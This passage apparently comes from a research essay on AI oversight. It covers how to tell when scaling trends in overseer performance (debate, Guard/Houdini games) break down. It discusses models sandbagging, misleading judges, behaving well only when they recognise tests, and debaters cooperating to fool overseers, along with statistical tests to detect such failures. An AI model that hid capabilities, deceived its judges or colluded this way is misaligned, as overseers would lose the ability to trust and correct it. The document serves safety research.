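### Why deception on request is a poor substitute

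Asking a model to deceive, as Engels and colleagues did, gives researchers control and lets them know when the model is lying. But deception on request differs from deception a model has learned, in ways that can bias the results in either direction.

The clearest evidence comes from work on detecting deception. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues took a probing method that could identify the flawed programs of a model deliberately trained to write them, with a score of 99.3% where guessing scores 50%. On models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training, the same method did no better than chance. A team that had tested it only on the first kind of deception would have expected near-perfect detection on the second.

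An instruction to mislead can also be easier to train away than misleading behaviour learned from reward. In Kenton's study, early versions of Alice sometimes wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer, and training soon overrode the instruction because the reward worked against it. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to mislead the judge because doing so was rewarded would not be corrected in this way.

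The sandbagging experiment has the same weakness. Its models learned to hold back through narrow training, and The Decoder reports that the habit may be more superficial than one a model develops by itself. The tasks were also short, with few chances for subtle sabotage. However, the team that trained the models knew exactly how the other team would respond and could prepare for it. Real systems may not have that advantage, so an artificial adversary may sometimes be harder to deal with than a real one.

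### Which changes would leave traces

Some of these changes begin within the range researchers can already test, so a careful team could detect them early, while others leave the measurements looking normal.

| Cause | Effect on the fitted curve | Trace inside the measured range |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Flat, then a steep fall | More cases where the critic rejects an answer but can't point to the flaw |
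| Persuasion by volume | Lower level when limits on length are lifted | Judges believe false claims as readily as true ones |
| Over-optimisation | Rise, then fall | The judge's score rises faster than true accuracy |
| Learning to convince | Lower level at the same general ability | Approval rises but correctness doesn't |
| Sandbagging | Models placed too low on the capability axis | Sometimes a jump in ability after training on a few verified answers |
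| Test awareness | Curve describes tests only | None in the test results |
| Cooperating debaters | Lower level and possibly a reversed slope | None until they begin to cooperate |

Detecting the first four traces requires ground truth and more than the win rate. In the baseline runs of Kenton's study, the reward alone would have looked like success. Another warning sign, which a team can look for without knowing the right answers, is judges that summarise claims instead of checking them. The traces appear only if the tests include the relevant conditions. A study with short arguments, strict word limits or no training against the judge would miss them even at large capability gaps.

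The last three causes depend on what the overseen system is trying to do, which can change while its measured skill stays the same. These causes can even make the data look better. Engels and colleagues found nearly flat Houdini lines in Debate and Wargames. The lines would look the same whether stronger models gain nothing in those games or have stopped showing what they can do.

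## What evidence would show that a trend has stopped holding

A detectable break in a trend is easiest to find when someone has published a prediction beforehand. A team fits a curve to existing models, publishes a forecast for the next generation with an uncertainty interval, and then measures the new models. METR's doubling times could be checked this way because METR had published a rate that results from later models could contradict. Oversight researchers have rarely published such forecasts.

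### Forecasting the next generation

The four games that Engels and colleagues studied would be a good place to start. Developers have since released many models stronger than the ChatGPT-4o version at the top of the old range, at 1377, so a team could test the old lines now:

- Freeze the fitted lines, the prompts and the rules of each game.
- List the new models, some above 1377 and some below it, before running any games.
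- Publish an interval for each new model's rating as Guard and as Houdini.
- Have the new models play the old ones, and compare the results with the intervals.

The new models below 1377 serve as a control. If they also miss the forecast, something other than capability has changed, such as how companies train their models or how Arena voters score them.

The new models have to play old ones because domain Elo ratings only have meaning relative to each other. Eight of the 14 original models have published weights, so anyone can still run them, but the strongest of these is Llama 3.3 70B, with an Elo of 1255. The proprietary models at the top of the range are harder to keep in their original form, and Engels and colleagues note that providers may have updated some of them even during the two months of testing. If six new models each played both roles against the eight open ones, with 50 matches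 per pairing in each role, each oversight game would require 4,800 matches.

The forecast would be imprecise, so this test would detect only a large break in the trend. If models again scatter around a fitted line with a standard deviation of 50 domain Elo points, the 95% interval for a new Houdini 100 points above the strongest tested model is about 147 points either way. If the line predicts an even match, any Guard win rate between 30% and 70% is consistent with the trend. Testing six new models at that level and averaging them narrows the interval only to about 108 points either way, or win rates of 35% to 65%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the original fitted line.

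An easier test requires no new games. Someone with the original win rates could fit the lines to the 11 models rated 1271 or below and predict results for the three rated above 1300. The interval for ChatGPT-4o would be about 173 points either way, so this test too could catch only a large error. But if the predictions failed, that would be a strong reason to distrust projections to 1777.

Four games with two roles each give eight trend lines. Even if every trend holds and the errors are independent, at least one result will fall outside its 95% interval about a third of the time. Elasky and colleagues handled the same problem with the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes several comparisons. With eight lines, the most surprising miss would count as evidence against a trend only if chance would produce it less than 0.6% of the time.

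### How many games it takes

A win rate near 50%, measured over 50 games, has a standard error of 7 points. That is also how much a win rate moves when one player gains 50 Elo points. A team that compares two conditions with 50 games each, such as an old Houdini and a new one, will therefore usually miss a shift of that size. The number of games needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

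where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true win rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Shift in domain Elo | Win rate moves from 50% to | Games needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53.6% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 760 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 190 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 50 |

With 50 games in each condition, the chance of detecting a 50-point Elo shift is only about 11%. Detection requires more games where oversight works well. A 50-point loss takes about 1,900 games per condition to detect if the Guard wins 90% of the time, and about 17,000 if it wins 99% of the time.

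Pooling games across opponents makes ratings more precise. Thirteen models played Wargames, so each played about 650 games in each role, and its rating is uncertain by only about 14 points if the matches were close. But pooling can also hide a break in the trend. If a new Houdini has found a trick that lowers one Guard's performance by 200 points and doesn't affect the other twelve, the average shift is 15 points, which is hard to tell from noise. A team should look at the individual pairings as well as the fitted rating.

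Adding new questions is much more useful than repeating the same ones. If a tenth of the variation in verdicts comes from the question itself, 760 debates on one of the Debate game's 20-question sets give about as much information as 160 independent debates, and no amount of repetition would raise that above 200. It's more efficient to have the same judge assess each question under both conditions. If its two verdicts differ on a fifth of the questions, about 300 questions are enough to detect the 7-point change.

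### Testing for a change of slope

Once several new models have played, the team can test whether one line still fits old and new models together. The standard method is the *Chow test*, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares the errors of a single line fitted to all the data with the errors of two separate lines, one for each group:

*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/2] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 4)]

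*S* is the sum of squared errors for the single line, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums for the two separate lines, and *n* is the number of models. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether they fit better than chance would explain. Suppose a team has 14 old models and six new ones, and *S*₁ + *S*₂ is 40,000. If *S* is 90,000, *F* is 10, well above the 5% threshold of 3.6. If *S* is 55,000, *F* is 3, and the team can't rule out chance.

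The threshold applies only if the team chose the dividing point beforehand. A team that tries every point and reports the best one will find breaks in pure noise. In large samples, allowing for that search raises the threshold from 3.0 to about 5.9. Dividing at 1377 is defensible because the original data end there.

The test also needs new models spread over a wide range. Suppose a Houdini line with a slope of 0.5 goes flat at 1377. With five new models evenly spaced over the next 200 points and the same scatter of 50, the standard error of the change in slope is about 0.36, so the plateau would be hard to distinguish from an unchanged slope. Spacing the five models over 400 points reduces the standard error to about 0.25, but the test would still detect the plateau only about half the time.

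*Cumulative sums* are better suited to slow drift, such as the chain in which the Guard's lead shrinks by 40 points at every step. The team keeps a running total of forecast errors instead of judging each one separately. In one common version, the team measures each error in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. A total above 4 triggers an alarm. The errors here are invented, and a positive error means the new Houdini was better than forecast.

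| New model | Forecast error | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

No single error is significant, but the total triggers the alarm at the ninth model. If the errors are independent, a false alarm comes only about once in 340 models, and a steady shift of one standard deviation takes about eight models to detect, which may be far too long to wait. The errors aren't fully independent, though, because they all come from the same fitted line, and the total will also drift if that line was slightly wrong from the start. The team can't tell from the total whether the trend changed or the line was wrong, but neither is a reason to keep trusting the projection.

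### Earlier warning signs

A win rate changes only after the overseer has started to lose. Some other signs may appear sooner, and two of them don't require the team to know the correct answers.

| Warning sign | What it detects | What it misses | Needs known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges check fewer claims | Judges that repeat arguments instead of testing them | Diligent judges that can't understand the work | No |
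| The critic's lead over the judge disappears | Debates that no longer give the judge new information | Critics that know the truth but can't convey it, or that hold back in use | Yes |
| Reward rises but true accuracy doesn't | Training that exploits the judge's mistakes | Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning | Yes |
| Confidence no longer follows accuracy | Persuasion that makes judges surer but not better | Judges that are equally unsure about everything | Yes |
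| Results change when the system can recognise a test | Good behaviour kept for tests | Cues that the experimenters haven't thought of | No |

The checking rate can fall while the score stays the same. The gpt-oss-20B judge checked much less once it had a critic's input, yet its macro-F1 hardly moved, so a team watching only the score would have missed the change. A few dozen transcripts are enough to see a change this large, but reliably detecting a fall from 82% to 72% would take about 270 transcripts in each condition. A judge could also learn to write explanations that look like checking.

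Reply length is easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the judge's correlation with the truth. When Kenton and colleagues trained models against a weakened judge, replies got shorter under every protocol, including debate with a rebuttal, where the judge stayed most reliable. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge's correlation with the truth falls may matter more than its starting level. If so, a team should plot that correlation during training and act on its slope.

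A test of the critic alone can overstate what the judge could gain from it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on correct answers in two ways. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was noisy.

A developer can check for the three signs that need known answers by mixing solved problems into the overseer's ordinary work and tracking its performance on them. This works only as long as the solved problems resemble the unsolved ones and the overseen system can't tell them apart.

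### Tasks with answers beyond human skill

Ordinary test questions soon become too easy for stronger systems, but on some tasks an overseer's verdict can be checked however capable the system is. In chess, the most familiar example, engines play far better than any person, and *tablebases* give the result of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. An experimenter can ask a club player or a weak model to judge whether White is winning after two much stronger players have argued about it. If the position is in a tablebase, the experimenter can check that verdict against the exact result.

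In 2023, members of the LessWrong forum tried a related game called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a stronger opponent with help from advisers who were stronger still, some of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. This resembles the situation people worry about with AI advice, but a handful of games can only illustrate how deceptive advice works. Estimating how often it succeeds would take hundreds of games at each of several capability gaps, which is feasible if models play the advisers and the player.

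Go also extends the range of capability gaps that can be tested, but its engines are less reliable as ground truth. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. An experimenter who used KataGo's evaluations as the correct answers would have marked some correct verdicts wrong in positions involving that weakness. A strong overseer could fail in the same way, since a system can be far better than its opponent on average and still lose to one tactic.

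Machine-checked proofs come closer to the work people want AI systems to do. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The experimenter can show an overseer an ordinary written argument while keeping hidden a formal proof or refutation that settles whether it is right. To test obfuscated arguments directly, the experimenter could also put one false step into proofs of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and measure how often critics find it, looking for the length at which performance drops. The checker guarantees only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that it matches the written one.

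An overseer can record a verdict on whether an experiment will replicate, or whether a proposed molecule will bind to its target, before anyone has run the test, then be scored against the result. These tasks look most like real research, but each answer may take months, and collecting 760 could take years. Chance also affects many outcomes, so a sensible verdict can turn out wrong. Old cases with known outcomes are faster to use, but the models may have seen the results in training.

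A break in the trend for chess oversight would mainly show that a break can occur and what it looks like. It would not give a direct estimate of where oversight of a software engineer or a scientist would break. In chess, the player and the engine agree on the rules and the goal, the engine can't alter the board, and every question has a definite answer. Real work has disputed goals and consequences that spread. The scales also differ, since 400 points of chess Elo and 400 points of Arena Elo measure different skills. If overseers of chess, proofs and delayed experiments all followed the same curve out to very large gaps, that would be considerably better evidence that the trend holds than the same result in only one of them.

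### Breaks that come from the metric

A sudden change in a score doesn't always mean that something sudden happened. There has been a long dispute about this over *emergent abilities*, which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, extrapolating an oversight curve is risky for the same reason.

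Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in model ability come mostly from researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all *L* digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are roughly independent, it scores with probability *p*^*L*, so a smooth rise in *p* looks like a sudden rise in the score. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for the same answers, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth improvements. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

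Oversight has many such metrics. Suppose an overseer must check 50 steps correctly to reach the right verdict, and its error rate on each step doubles with every 100-point increase in the capability gap.

| Gap | Error rate per step | Whole verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 67% |
| 400 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 500 | 3.2% | 20% |

A straight line through the first three verdict rates projects 62% at a gap of 500, but the actual rate is 20%. The overseer did not change over that range, and a team that had plotted the error per step could have predicted the collapse. Even when the metric explains a sudden drop like this, the drop still matters to anyone who relies on the verdicts.

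Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute some apparent jumps in ability to small test sets. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100. Small tests can also hide rare failures until they become common. An overseer that errs 2% of the time has a 67% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

The replies have shown that better metrics don't remove every jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit can reward answers that are far off. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also consider the threshold for counting a jump too strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four model sizes get 8.5 on the scale Schaeffer and colleagues used, and a jump had to score more than 100 to count.

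*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises another of the smooth metrics, the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option scores about 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Berti and colleagues report that the same study tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps under smoother metrics.

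Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. They trained the same model many times from different random starting points and found that the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned the task. In one experiment, they partly reset a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs scored near zero because the model never learned the answer format, and others reached at least 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The two clusters remained under a continuous metric. The chance of a run landing in the better cluster rose smoothly with model size, even though performance could appear to jump in any single series of models.

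Developers usually train only one frontier model of each size, so if a new overseer falls far below the curve, it is hard to tell whether the trend has changed or the training run was unlucky. Zhao and colleagues recommend extrapolating the probability of success and the performance of successful runs separately, but nobody can estimate a probability from one run. Training smaller copies from several starting points would at least show whether their skill levels tend to fall into separate clusters.

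Jumps can also occur during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very small and then rose abruptly, at different times in different runs. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. The rise coincided with changes in *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to select which earlier words to use. Copying the new attention patterns into an earlier version of the model recovered most of the ability.

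These models are tiny, and the tasks are simple. Still, a team that tests an overseen system halfway through training could miss an ability that appears a little later, and a continuous metric would not help the team predict it. The attention result suggests that looking inside the model might help, if researchers knew which patterns to look for.

Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. None of its twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition across the whole population of models, although some curves were wavy. An individual model can still show a jump when the curve for many models is smooth, and a developer about to deploy that model needs to know about the jump.

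When an oversight score suddenly falls, the team can rescore the same transcripts step by step, add more test questions, and repeat the test with other models or training runs. If the fall disappears in the step-by-step scores, the team has probably fitted the wrong curve and can fit a better one. If the fall remains, the old curve no longer applies.

### Failures that no measurement reveals

An oversight failure is hardest to detect when it produces the same records as success, for example because a system behaves well only on tests or a judge is fooled into reporting no problems.

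More tests of the same kind can't rule out that oversight fails only outside tests. Suppose a developer believes there is an 80% chance that oversight is sound, a 10% chance that it fails visibly in 5% of tests, and a 10% chance that it fails only outside tests. After 100 tests without a failure, the developer can almost dismiss the visible kind, and the chance that oversight is sound rises to about 89%. It will stay there after 1,000 tests or a million, because oversight that fails only outside tests would also pass every one. Only a different kind of evidence can raise the figure, such as delayed outcomes from real use or results from tests that are indistinguishable from deployment.

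The 10% in this example is a judgement that no oversight experiment supplies. A forecaster should state it separately from the fitted curve instead of widening the curve's interval to account for it. Suppose the curve projects a win rate of 79% for the next model, and the forecaster puts the chance that the curve still applies at 70%. If nothing is known about the win rate when it doesn't apply, the overall win rate lies between 55% (if oversight then always fails) and 85% (if it always succeeds). Measuring more games at the old gaps would make the 79% more precise but would barely narrow that range, because its width comes almost entirely from the 30% chance that the curve no longer applies. Testing the next model on tasks with known answers could reduce the 30%, but only by ruling out failures that such tests can reveal.
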